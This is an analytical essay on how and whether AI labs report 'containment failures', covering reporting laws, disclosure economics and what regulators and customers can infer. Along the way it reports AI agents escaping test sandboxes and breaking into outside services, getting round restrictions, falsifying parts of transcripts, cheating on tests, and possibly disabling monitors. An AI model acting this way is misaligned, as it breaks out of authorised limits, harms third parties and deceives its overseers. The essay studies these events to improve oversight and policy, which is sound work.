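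Labs may comply anyway, because the federal government is a large customer and can put pressure on them in other ways. In February, Nolan reports, Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. The dispute was not about incident reporting, but it shows that a lab can suffer for displeasing the government even if it has not broken a reporting law.

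A few days after its statement on disclosure, the task force held its first formal meeting and assigned Emil Michael to work out how labs should tell the government about breaches, hacks and similar events, Hoefer reports. Michael is the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, so his department has to win the labs' trust while fighting one of them, Anthropic, in court. Anthropic's lawyers would have good reason to worry about giving the department a frank account of what went wrong, unless the process limits how it can use the reports. One advantage of choosing Michael is that many containment failures raise national security questions that a consumer protection agency could not easily judge.

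### The voluntary practices

The day after that meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the guidance that defines control incidents. It sets out ten voluntary practices, three of which concern reporting. According to Hoefer, the guidance includes channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with the three agencies. Labs that follow it would also keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what agents did and find the root cause. A report based on this work would be far more informative than the date and short summary that the state laws require.

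Other recommendations would affect how many incidents a lab finds and how it counts them. The agencies want labs to set criteria and severity scores for control incidents and to create channels for outsiders to report them. Such a channel would help a victim like Hugging Face only once it suspected whose agent was responsible. The agencies also recommend independent external auditors, and Johnson reports that they caution against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that labs had come to rely almost entirely on such monitoring because of the volume of data. If the monitoring models miss an incident, a lab can follow every reporting practice and still not report it.

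Important parts of the federal approach are unfinished. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. It still listed as future work sharing incident information and clarifying which responsibilities belong to developers, deployers and users. Both issues are basic when a contractor builds the test, a lab supplies the model and a third company suffers the intrusion.

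The Accord provides for independent audits as well as internal controls, according to Free Press Journal. Audits could make incidents easier to find, especially if labs log every outgoing connection from a test for auditors to examine, but they do not make labs report incidents. If auditors' contracts allow them to tell only the lab about an unreported incident, their findings will help the lab but will not inform the government.

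### The proposals before Congress

Congress could turn these expectations into law, and in September Merken and Scarcella described two proposals to do so. One bill would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. The other proposal, in the Senate, would establish a duty of care. Companies would have to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent their systems from causing harm, and the secretary of commerce could seek evidence of those steps.

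The first would come closer to a duty to report containment failures, because it would apply before anyone was hurt. But a trigger based on evading oversight might miss failures that began with human error. OpenAI's agents got round restrictions, so the trigger would probably cover them. Anthropic's models reached real systems because of a misconfiguration, and a lawyer could argue that they did not try to evade oversight. Whether the bill covered these cases would depend on how it defined dangerous behaviour.

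The duty of care would deal better with the misconfiguration, since leaving a test connected to the internet looks like a failure to take reasonable steps. But as Merken and Scarcella describe the proposal, it relies on the commerce secretary to seek evidence, and an official who did not know that anything had gone wrong might never ask. The two approaches would work better together, because the department could use the reports to decide which labs to question.

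Whether either proposal would override the reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois depends on its final text. A federal reporting duty displaces a state one if Congress says it should, if a company cannot obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs the federal one. A lab could normally comply with both by filing two reports. The executive order, the Accord and the agencies' guidance do not override the state duties because they are voluntary.

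A federal override would do the most damage if it removed the state reporting duties without replacing them, since even a narrow trigger is better than none. Congress could also avoid the conflict by setting a higher federal standard. California's emergency office could then accept that standard in place of its own, and a lab could satisfy both governments with one report. Congress was still hearing evidence in early December. Leiserson (2026), in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, urged two House Oversight subcommittees to provide the leadership needed to "shore up our institutions" against AI-enabled cyber risk.

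## What can be inferred from a lab that reports nothing

By early August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, while Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the major Chinese developers had disclosed nothing comparable. In *The Courtesy Regime*, harmoniousdiscourse argues that where no law requires reports, a lab's silence is "evidence of nothing at all", so readers should not take this difference as a sign of either safety or concealment.

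A lab that reports no containment failures does not necessarily have a clean record, but its silence can still be evidence. Silence would be worthless as evidence only if a lab that had a failure were exactly as likely to stay silent as a lab that had none. OpenAI and Anthropic have published failures of their own, so labs with failures do sometimes report them. It is harder to work out how much a lab's silence should count, and in which direction.

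### The arithmetic of silence

Let p be the probability that a lab had at least one containment failure in a given period, as judged before anyone has heard from the lab. The detection probability, q, is the chance that the lab notices a failure that has occurred. The disclosure probability, d, is the chance that it reports a failure it has noticed. Assume that a lab without failures reports none and, for now, that outsiders learn of failures only from the lab.

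A lab reports a failure only if it had one, noticed it and chose to report it. The chance of a report is therefore pqd, and the chance of silence is 1 − pqd. The chance that a lab had a failure and stayed silent, because it either missed the failure or kept quiet about it, is p(1 − qd). Dividing this by the chance of silence gives the probability that a silent lab had a failure:

P(failure given silence) = p(1 − qd) / (1 − pqd)

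The table uses p = 0.6. All the values are illustrative, and none is an estimate for a real lab.

| Detection probability (q) | Disclosure probability (d) | Chance that a silent lab had a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 18% |

If a lab has a one-half chance of detecting a failure and a one-half chance of reporting one it detects, silence lowers the probability of a failure from 60% to 53%, which is weak evidence that none occurred. A strict reporting law that raised the chance of reporting, d, to 0.95 would lower the figure only to 44%. Even perfect compliance would leave it at 43%, because half of all failures would go undetected. Silence becomes fairly reassuring only when the lab is also good at finding its failures, so a duty to report does little unless labs must also look for them. A duty to look also does little on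 its own, because if a lab finds nearly every failure but reports only half of them, the probability of a failure given silence is still 45%.

harmoniousdiscourse comes close to being right if both probabilities are low. With q at 0.2 and d at 0.3, silence moves the estimate from 60% to 58.5%, a change that an insurer could reasonably ignore. Detection may well have been that poor before the summer. Anthropic had noticed none of its break-ins until it went looking, and its first search missed one.

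The formula does not account for how many failures a lab has had or whether they are independent. A lab with several failures has several chances to notice and report one. If it had five, each with an independent 25% chance of becoming known, the chance that all five would stay hidden is about 24%, so silence would be better evidence against many failures than against one. But failures at the same lab are rarely independent, because a single gap in the logs or piece of legal advice can hide all five.

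The failures that people found by searching old records took three months or more to surface, so a lab's silence about last month is much weaker evidence that no failure occurred than its silence about last year. q and d also differ between labs in ways that outsiders can't see, so outsiders can't tell a lab that has searched 100,000 test runs and found nothing from one that has never opened its logs.

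### Why silence might be expected to unravel

A well-known argument in economics holds that buyers should treat silence as an admission. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates it with a seller of boxed apples. Each box can hold 100 apples. The seller is not allowed to lie about the number but can leave the box unlabelled, and buyers know that the seller has counted.

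A buyer who sees an unlabelled box should assume it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". Likewise, a label that reads "at least six" means the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Sellers gain nothing by being vague, so they state the true number. Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist who will never deal with the same buyer again, and who therefore has the most to gain from misleading people. If he is right, a law requiring disclosure adds nothing to a ban on lying.

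Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal but not falsify them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best by revealing everything.

If an AI lab with no containment failures published its record, customers would know that the silent labs were worse on average. A lab with one minor failure would then publish it to avoid being grouped with labs that had major ones. The next-best lab would follow, and so on, until only the worst had any reason to stay silent. Economists call this process unravelling. By the end of it, customers would be almost certain that a silent lab had something to hide.

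In the formula above, silence slightly lowers the chance of a failure, whereas in Grossman's market it raises it almost to certainty. The difference comes from how a clean lab behaves. The formula assumes that a clean lab stays silent because it has nothing to report, while in Grossman's market it would label its box. To allow for both possibilities, let v be the chance that a clean lab publishes convincing proof of its clean record:

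P(failure given silence) = p(1 − qd) / [p(1 − qd) + (1 − p)(1 − v)]

With p still at 0.6 and both q and d at 0.5, the probability that a silent lab has had a failure is 53% if clean labs never prove their records, as before. It rises to 92% if nine in ten of them do. If v, the share of clean labs that prove their records, is 0.25, the same as qd, the probability stays at 60%. Only in that case is silence not evidence either way, because clean labs break their silence exactly as often as labs with failures do. Whether silence should count for or against a lab therefore depends largely on how easily a clean lab can show that it is clean.

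### Where the premises fail

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews evidence, mainly from health care, education and finance, and concludes that unravelling often does not occur in practice. In an essay, harmoniousdiscourse lists four conditions for unravelling and finds that frontier AI violates nearly all of them: disclosure must be nearly free, the audience must know that the firm has the information, outsiders must be able to verify what the firm says, and the audience must pay attention. That is broadly right, although some of the conditions fail much more clearly than others. A further condition, Grossman's ban on lying, roughly holds because US consumer protection and securities law can punish a lab for false statements.

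The condition that customers know the lab has the information is the one that most clearly fails. In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom acknowledged that his own model took this idea to an extreme by letting the buyer verify even a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". He suggested that later work could drop the assumption.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price but would not change its future earnings. One explanation is that a silent seller may have nothing to disclose, an idea that *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* traces to Dye and several later writers. Buyers therefore can't assume the worst about every silent seller, and a seller with bad enough news can hide among those with nothing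 to disclose. *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture notes, calls this the "benefit of doubt".

Suppose every lab has a risk score from 0 to 100, all scores are equally likely, and half the labs have never measured theirs. Customers can't tell whether a silent lab has measured its score. They will end up treating it as if it scored about 59, because that is the average for the silent group, which combines labs that have not measured, averaging 50, with labs that have measured and scored above 59, averaging 79. A lab that discovers it scores 40 will publish, while one that discovers it scores 90 will stay silent and be treated as a 59. About two in five of the labs that know their scores stay silent. Even if only a fifth of all labs had not measured, about three in ten of those that had would still stay silent.

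Anthropic's silence in June 2026 was innocent, because it did not yet know about the break-ins its models had carried out from April onwards. A customer who assumed that Anthropic was hiding something would have been wrong, even though failures had occurred.

Verification is nearly as difficult. Grossman's buyer can check the seller's claim by opening the box and counting, but evidence of containment failures is mostly in a lab's own logs. A clean record is also harder to verify than a failure, because an auditor has to rule out every possible failure instead of confirming one. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) consider the related question of whether a firm that knows nothing about its product's risks could hire an auditor to certify its ignorance. They assume it could not, because a private auditor can't find out what a firm knows,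 whereas the state can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath.

Certifiers have solved easier versions of this problem. Dranove and Jin describe how an association of American fire underwriters set up a bureau in 1894 that tested electrical devices for a fee, which let makers of good devices stand out. The bureau could test the devices itself, whereas a containment record is a history of what happened inside a company. The outside investigators at OpenAI found that agents had falsified parts of that history in some transcripts.

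Disclosure also has a cost. In Verrecchia's classic 1983 model of costly disclosure, as described in Zhu's slides *Verrecchia (1983)*, a manager releases news only if it is better than some threshold. Investors then can't tell whether withheld news is truly bad or just not good enough to justify the cost of releasing it. For a lab, the costs include lawsuits and giving rivals details of its test systems and unreleased models. Zhu adds that the cost may fall over time and the threshold with it, which could help explain why some news comes late. A lab might, for instance, be more willing to discuss a breakout once the model involved is on sale.

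harmoniousdiscourse counts damage to a lab's reputation as one of these costs, but that is only partly right. Customers think less of a firm that reveals bad news in Grossman's market too, and the firm reveals it anyway because they would think even less of it if it kept quiet. Reputational damage stops unravelling only if it goes beyond what the facts justify, for instance because the press treats the one lab that spoke as the only lab that lost control of its models.

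Whether the last condition, attention, holds probably depends on the customer. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* finds that even a small share of naively optimistic consumers, who always buy as if a product were very safe, weakens a firm's incentive to disclose. Millions of chatbot subscribers may resemble those consumers, but a bank's security department or a large insurer should not.

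harmoniousdiscourse concludes from these failures that voluntary disclosure can't become complete. That follows, but the stronger claim that silence is evidence of nothing does not. In the risk-score example, customers rightly treated a silent lab as a 59 when the average for all labs was 50.

### The incentive not to look

A law that requires labs to report the failures they know about can give them a reason not to look for failures. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, describe this as a paradox: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a seller who shows no test results is hiding bad ones, and the seller can dispel that suspicion only by testing and publishing. When disclosure is mandatory and sellers obey the law, buyers infer that a seller who shows no results has not tested,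 so they have no reason to think its product is worse than average.

Polinsky and Shavell extend the argument to cases where finding out is expensive. Suppose customers would pay 100 for a lab's service if they knew it had no containment failures and 40 if they knew it had some, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Assume for the moment that a lab can prove a clean result.

Under a duty to report, a lab that searches its logs will earn 100 or 40 depending on what it finds, an average of 70. A lab that does not search will also earn 70, because customers will assume from its silence that it does not know whether a failure occurred. Searching does not raise the lab's average earnings, so even a small cost is enough to deter the lab from doing it.

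If there is no duty to report and half the labs search, customers will pay only 60 for the service of a silent lab, since some silent labs are hiding failures. A lab that searches can publish a clean result and earn 100, or keep quiet about a bad one and earn 60, for an average of 80. A lab that does not search earns 60, so searching is now worth 20.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, searching still has some value to a firm that must report what it finds, because the firm can adjust its price to what it learns. But the value is always lower than under voluntary disclosure, so fewer firms search. They conclude that either rule can be better for society, and they found no simple way to tell which is better in a given market.

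The argument for voluntary disclosure is weaker for AI labs than for most firms. The whole advantage of voluntary disclosure is that more firms look for failures and those with good results publish them. If a lab can't prove a clean result, customers won't reward it for one, and much of that advantage disappears. But a duty to report then gives the lab an even stronger incentive not to look, because a search can only damage its reputation or leave it unchanged.

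This effect could cancel out the benefit of a reporting law. If the law raised d from 0.5 to 0.95 but led labs to search less, so that q fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the chance that a silent lab had a failure would be 53%, the same as before the law. The theory shows the direction of the effect but not its size. Labs have other reasons to search, such as fixing a fault before it does damage, and Anthropic reviewed its old test runs when no law clearly required it to. But it did so after a rival's disclosure, and it could still have withheld the results.

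Making labs pay for the harm they cause would help less than one might hope. Polinsky and Shavell find that if firms must compensate customers for all harm, however careful the firms were, it no longer matters whether disclosure is mandatory, because customers don't need to worry about the risk. But containment failures mostly harm outside organisations, which don't choose the lab and can't claim compensation for an intrusion they haven't noticed. If firms pay only when they have been careless, the results in Polinsky and Shavell's model are the same as with no liability, because firms take the required care and owe nothing.

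Requiring labs to look for containment failures would address the problem more directly. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly regulate how firms search for risks, it should also make them disclose what they find. But real rules leave gaps. American regulations required bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to half an hour of flame but not the toxicity of the smoke. A rule that made labs search only the records of their hacking tests would have a similar gap. It could easily have missed the RubyGems attack, which by OpenAI's account came from agents working on benign tasks.

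A duty to report also depends on someone being able to check what a lab knew. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can find this out at least some of the time. If it never can, a lab can look for failures, find one and claim ignorance, and only the labs that would have reported anyway will comply.

### Why the most candid lab can look the most dangerous

The number of incidents a lab publishes depends on how many it had, how many it found and how many it chose to disclose. Suppose one lab had four containment failures, found three and published all three. Another had 20, found five and published one. Anyone who ranked the labs by published incidents would consider the first lab three times as dangerous as the second, even though it had a fifth as many failures.

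harmoniousdiscourse makes this point about the summer of 2026, calling the public record "the confessions of the confessing". The essay's example of a lab that benefited from silence rests on its mistake about the UK test, but the argument does not need the example. If customers treat the number of published incidents as a measure of danger, every lab has a reason to publish fewer, and the number becomes an even worse measure.

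Labs may also be selective about which incidents they publish. harmoniousdiscourse largely agrees with critics who saw the July disclosures as a form of marketing, since a model that can break into a well-defended company must be very capable. On that view, impressive breakouts will be overrepresented in the record relative to embarrassing mistakes. The essay says it would count against this view if a lab disclosed a failure that materially harmed the lab and did nothing to advertise its model's abilities. Anthropic's October disclosures at least partly meet that test. Twenty incomplete visa applications and a false tip to the police are hard to see as advertising, though it is unclear how much publishing them harmed the company.

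Comparisons between labs are somewhat fairer when labs publish how many runs they searched. Anthropic published this number, so outsiders can calculate the rate of containment failures it found. But a lab that reads its transcripts carelessly will miss failures and report a low rate.

Comparisons are more reliable when the same outsider tests several labs' models and publishes everything it finds, because a lab's candour then can't affect its ranking. The UK government's test came close to this, but a proper comparison would also require knowing how many runs each model had.

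### Leaks, victims and outside researchers

The calculation so far assumes that only the lab can reveal a failure. One objection is that victims notice intrusions, employees leak information and researchers search the web, so if nobody has reported anything about a lab, there may well be nothing to report.

The objection is sound in principle. Let r be the chance that outsiders discover a failure the lab has not disclosed, trace it to the lab and make it public. In the first formula, the chance that a failure stays hidden falls from 1 − qd to (1 − qd)(1 − r). With p at 0.6, q and d at 0.5 and r at 0.3, the chance that a lab had a failure when nobody has reported one is 44%, so silence would be as informative as under the strict reporting law in the table. To lower that chance to 18%, outsiders would have to expose about eight in ten undisclosed failures.

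The known cases of 2026 can't be used to estimate r, because they exclude failures that nobody found. They do show that a victim can miss an intrusion, as two did in Anthropic's cases, or notice it immediately but not learn its source for months, as RubyGems did.

r must also vary greatly with the kind of failure. Agents that write thousands of messages on a public wiki leave evidence that anyone can read. An agent that copies a few hundred rows from a company's private database leaves traces that only the company can see, and only if the company keeps good logs. If an agent switches off a monitor inside its own lab, the public will probably find out only from an employee. The absence of outside reports is therefore fairly good evidence that a lab's agents have not caused a large failure in public view, but poor evidence about other kinds of failure.

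The risk of exposure can also make labs more candid. *No news is good news*, a study of voluntary disclosure and litigation, notes that concealing bad news is risky because outside sources may reveal it, which can lead to costly lawsuits. A lab that expects a victim to go public therefore has good reason to disclose the failure first. This raises d, but mainly for failures that outsiders are likely to find anyway. It has little effect on d for failures inside the lab and none for failures the lab has not noticed.

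In an August essay, harmoniousdiscourse predicted that if silent labs were hiding failures, an incident at one of them would later surface through a leak, a whistleblower or a lawsuit instead of an announcement. The essay listed Google among the silent labs, and Google's Gemini case later came out through a newspaper's question. This only partly matches the prediction, because a press enquiry need not involve a leak. The Gemini test is also undated, so nobody can say whether Google already had a failure to disclose in August. The case still supports both sides of the argument, since an outsider prompted the disclosure and, for nearly two months before that, Google's silence had looked the same as a clean record.

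Outside reports also change what can be inferred from a lab's silence. Before researchers linked OpenAI to RubyGems, the company might not have known that its agents were involved. Afterwards, it had package names and dates to search for, so it was much more likely to find the evidence if its logs were complete. If a lab still says nothing some weeks after receiving such details, it has most likely either chosen not to answer or kept records too poor to answer from, and customers should worry in both cases.

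## What regulators, customers and rival labs cannot see

Regulators, customers and rival labs have to make decisions about a lab before anyone can tell what its silence about containment failures means. Regulators decide what to require and whom to inspect. Customers decide whether to connect the lab's agents to their own systems, and rival labs judge whether their own tests might have the same fault as another lab's.

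### What regulators did not know in July

A regulator setting a standard for sandboxes needs to know why they fail. A rule that engineers must check the network before each test would prevent most failures if the usual cause is a connection they left open by mistake. It would achieve little if models usually get out of well-built sandboxes, and the regulator might then have to require something more expensive, such as staff who watch every test as it runs. The public cases include both kinds of failure, and most come from two companies.

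OpenAI's first announcement about Hugging Face left this open. Within days, Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders still needed to know. Some of their questions came from the AI researcher Stephen Casper, who was asking how alarming the event was. They added others about OpenAI's precautions and plans. The table lists several of the questions alongside what OpenAI and the investigators it invited had made public by the end of August.

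| Question in July | What was public by the end of August |
|---|---|
| How hard was the sandbox to leave? | Agents had already reached the internet without permission during training in May |
| What pressures did the task put on the agents? | Many agents wrongly suspected that the scorer would reject their answers |
| How did OpenAI detect the breach? | Through an alert about separate activity in its own systems, six days after the intrusion ended |
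| Had there been warnings? | Yes: sightings in May, an alert on 27 June, and the takeover of an internal service, found on 5 July |
| How quickly did OpenAI tell those affected? | It told Hugging Face on 20 July and promised on 28 July to notify four other services |

The answers about detection and warnings came 36 days after the announcement, and they change what a regulator would want to fix. In July the incident looked like a single sandbox failure, but by late August it appeared that the company had received several warnings over eight weeks and had not connected them. A standard written in July might have covered the sandbox but not who reads the alerts or who can stop a test. A California incident report would not have had to include any of this information.

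A regulator that wants to warn others also needs to learn of failures early. If a law had required OpenAI to report the takeover it found on 5 July within 72 hours, the report would have arrived by 8 July, the day before the intrusion into Hugging Face began. Under California's 15-day deadline, it could have arrived as late as 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. Even the faster report would have left an agency one day to act, and it could not have named Hugging Face as the target. But the agency could have asked how OpenAI meant to restart its tests safely, as Arnold and Llerena did later that month. OpenAI had restarted them on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

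An agency that asks for evidence long after an incident may find it gone. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. A lab could file its report on time and delete the logs a month later, unless something else, such as a lawsuit, required it to keep them. Arnold and Llerena want authorities to have investigative powers because officials often won't know which details they need until after a serious event.

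### What California can learn from its own law

According to the Carnegie study by Ziosi and others, California trusts the labs under SB 53 to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the labs' claims. The study lists sorting incident information among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. One of its writers has since joined Cal OES, so the office should have good advice on how to sort reports, but it may not have any reports to sort.

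The study also predicts that incidents such as unauthorised access to outside databases will probably become more frequent and more serious. This is plausible, but California has no good way to check it because nobody has a reliable count for 2026 to compare with 2027. If Cal OES records no incidents for 2026 and five for 2027, models may have become harder to contain, or labs may just have started to comply.

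A narrow trigger also makes the law slow to fix, because a state that collects few reports gets little evidence that its definition leaves things out. In 2026, the evidence came from outside those reports. A month after disclosing the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

### Requests, early access and published reports

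Regulators have other sources of information, some of which are better than incident reports for certain purposes. The EU's AI Office has shown that a regulator can ask labs how many incidents they have had. But a lab can only count the failures it has found, and the office has to choose which labs to ask. According to harmoniousdiscourse, about 38 staff enforce the EU's rules against frontier developers, so the office may take a long time to question a lab that has given it no cause for suspicion.

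In the United States, officials can examine some models before release under the White House's voluntary framework. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79* says that the review covers cybersecurity capabilities, and that the government may in practice treat the framework as mandatory, since it has already tried several times to restrict access to frontier models. Officials who test a model themselves will probably learn more about what it can do than they would from any incident report, but they won't necessarily learn what it did in the lab's own tests.

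A review before release also misses any model a lab never plans to release. Mills (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that staff at both companies feared some models were too powerful ever to release. More than two dozen sources told Mills that the gap between what AI can do and what people can control was widening dangerously fast. These are fears, not findings, but the people who hold them are among the few who can see the models. If a lab kept such a model for internal use, the model most likely to cause a serious containment failure might never come up for review.

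Regulators can also read the safety reports that labs publish about their models. California requires a version of these, called transparency reports, but lets developers redact them to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security (Inside Global Tech, *California governor signs landmark AI safety legislation*, 2025). Some redactions are sensible, because an exact account of a sandbox's weak points would help attackers, but readers cannot check the lab's reasons for making them.

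Outside research can reveal a tendency in models before it does much damage. A few months before the Hugging Face breach, according to Arnold and Llerena, METR reported that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. One model, asked to update a web app, instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. A regulator who read that report would have had good reason to worry about how labs ran their tests, but could not have known that one lab's agents were already escaping containment.

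### Scrutiny of the labs that spoke

A regulator with few inspectors will tend to start with the labs it knows have had incidents, and in 2026 those were mostly the labs that had disclosed them. Four days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) quoted Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin thought the unreleased model appeared to have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety framework, which requires safeguards to be in place before development continues. He wanted to know whether OpenAI disputed this and what it planned to do.

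Calvin could ask this fair question only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the incident. Nobody could ask it of a lab that had kept its incidents secret. Legislators were also limited to the incidents that labs had disclosed. On 6 August, the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) argued for a new law, using the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures as its examples. Lawmakers would be designing the law around those two labs' failures, though it would presumably apply to other labs too.

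Arnold and Llerena warned in July that as long as reporting stayed almost entirely voluntary, companies that offered information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly deserved the attention they received, since their models had broken into real systems. But a regulator that inspects only the labs that volunteer information will learn nothing about weaknesses at other labs. Its standards may then fit the labs it inspected well and miss failures elsewhere.

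### What a customer can find out

A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers faces two risks. A supplier's agents might misbehave while working for the hospital, and agents that a supplier is testing might break into the hospital's systems even if the hospital has never bought anything from that supplier. The hospital can learn little about either risk from a supplier's clean published record.

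Contracts mostly deal with the customer's own data. European data protection law, for example, requires a lab that handles personal data for a customer to tell the customer about a breach without undue delay. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server during a test has not touched that customer's data, so the lab doesn't have to mention it. A large bank or a government department could negotiate a clause requiring notice of any containment failure. This would be useful because the lab would breach the contract if it hid a failure it knew about. But a small business on a standard subscription can't negotiate such a clause, and a bank that receives a confidential notice may not be free to warn anyone else.

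Customers may also be exposed through a supplier they already use. OpenAI's July update did not name the four other services its agents had entered. A company that used one of those services could not tell from the update whether to check its own accounts, and had to rely on the service to pass on the warning.

Labs publish system cards with new models to describe how they tested them. Customers can use the cards to compare what models can do and how often they misbehave in particular tests, but a card can only cover what the lab knew when it wrote it. Anthropic found in August that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system in January, so no card written before August could have included the break-in.

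Containment failures can matter to customers. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was already on sale, and a customer that gives an agent access to its records relies on the same company to notice when something goes wrong. Some customers might still reasonably ignore these failures. A lab often tests a model with its safeguards removed, and a hospital that buys the model will not use that version. A failure caused by a badly connected test is also better evidence about the lab's engineers than about the product.

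### Why ratings cannot fill the gap

Customers who don't have time to read system cards can turn to outside ratings. The best known, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, graded nine companies in July. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C, according to harmoniousdiscourse. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic also received a B+ for information sharing.

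The index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. By then, Anthropic's models had carried out at least two of their break-ins, in January and April, and nobody at the company had noticed either one. The B+ for information sharing was justified, because Anthropic published more than most of its rivals. But the graders could assess only what Anthropic had disclosed, and it could not disclose break-ins it had not noticed. eWeek warns buyers that a strong score for disclosure or governance does not show how a model will behave in a specific deployment.

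Narrower ratings have the same limit. In August 2026, Guidelight assessed five labs' containment plans, a subject much closer to that summer's failures. An outsider can read such a plan and judge whether it explains who would shut a model down, how quickly, and whom the lab would tell, but the plan won't show how many times a model has already escaped. A lab with an excellent plan may have had more failures than a lab with a vague one.

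Digital Matters' *An AI Containment Plan Is Held to a Lower Bar* (2026) compares the labs' published plans with what companies already expect from more ordinary suppliers, such as hosting and payment providers, which must meet incident-response requirements with fixed deadlines and annual testing. The article argues that even the material published by the lab that discloses most could not satisfy the EU's data protection law, the payment card industry's security standard or SOC 2, a common audit for service companies.

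The comparison is a little unfair, because hosting companies don't usually publish their full plans either, and a lab may have a much better plan than the one on its website. The main difference is that someone outside a payment company checks that its plan exists and works. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026) proposes rigorous outside assessment of the leading labs' safety and security practices. One of its contributors comes from UL Solutions, which grew out of the American fire underwriters' testing bureau. An auditor with access to a lab's logs could tell customers things they can't learn from published plans, provided that the audit covered past incidents as well as current practices.

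### What rival labs could fix

Rival labs are best placed to act on news of a failure, since they run similar tests and can search their own records. Anthropic found its first three break-ins within three days of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's staff had first seen agents on the internet about eight weeks earlier. If OpenAI had warned its rivals then, Anthropic might have started its search in late May, though a vague private warning is easier to ignore than a widely reported breach.

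A private warning can also reach another lab quickly. Irregular, the contractor in Anthropic's cases, told OpenAI about a similar failure before Anthropic published anything. But the two labs happened to share that contractor. A lab that used another contractor, or a university that ran its own tests, would have heard nothing until Anthropic's announcement on 30 July.

Labs also need to know about failures at other labs in order to interpret their own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rated three of the summer's incidents Level 2 on its scale for loss of control, and raised the question of whether the labs had crossed a shared threshold of capability. If so, any lab with a comparable model should expect similar trouble, however good its engineers are. Otherwise, OpenAI and Anthropic may simply have run their tests badly. Evidence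 from the labs that have published little would help decide between these explanations.

Silence about incidents can also lead other labs to lower their standards. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. harmoniousdiscourse notes that the clause has serious conditions, including a public acknowledgement and a limit on how much the change may increase risk. But a lab that sees a rival release models quickly, with light safeguards and no reported incidents, may conclude that light safeguards are enough. That conclusion would be unsound if the rival had had several incidents and not reported them.

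### The cost of speaking first

Labs would probably all gain from sharing the faults they find, but each has a reason to leave it to the others. Suppose that each of five labs finds one fault a year that the others might have too. Telling them does the lab 3 units of harm, through embarrassment and legal risk, and spares each of the other four labs 2 units. If all five share, each suffers 3 units of harm and is spared 8. But a lab that keeps quiet while the other four share is still spared 8 and suffers none of the harm from sharing. If every lab reasons this way, none of them shares and they all miss the benefit.

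A lab risks less by disclosing a fault privately, because rivals learn about it but the press does not. The lab may still be tempted to stay quiet. A group of labs could exclude members that never contribute, but it would have to work out whether they were hiding faults or had found none, which is the problem customers and regulators already have.

A trusted outsider can help by pooling incidents across companies. METR's risk report in May did this for four companies and did not break down the total by company. Arnold and Llerena suggest that governments could similarly let companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that no company suffers for looking for incidents. Labs could learn a good deal about common faults this way, but the pooled reports would not help customers choose a supplier or regulators decide whom to inspect.

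In September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. A common tester could compare models fairly. But many of the known failures happened during testing, including one at the UK government's institute, so the body would need rules for reporting its own failures as well as the labs'.

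It is harder to say how much disclosure harms a lab. harmoniousdiscourse writes that the press portrayed OpenAI and Anthropic as having lost control of their systems. Yet Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their offer price in November, even though it had published several sets of failures since July. The shares might have opened higher without the disclosures, but investors still wanted them.

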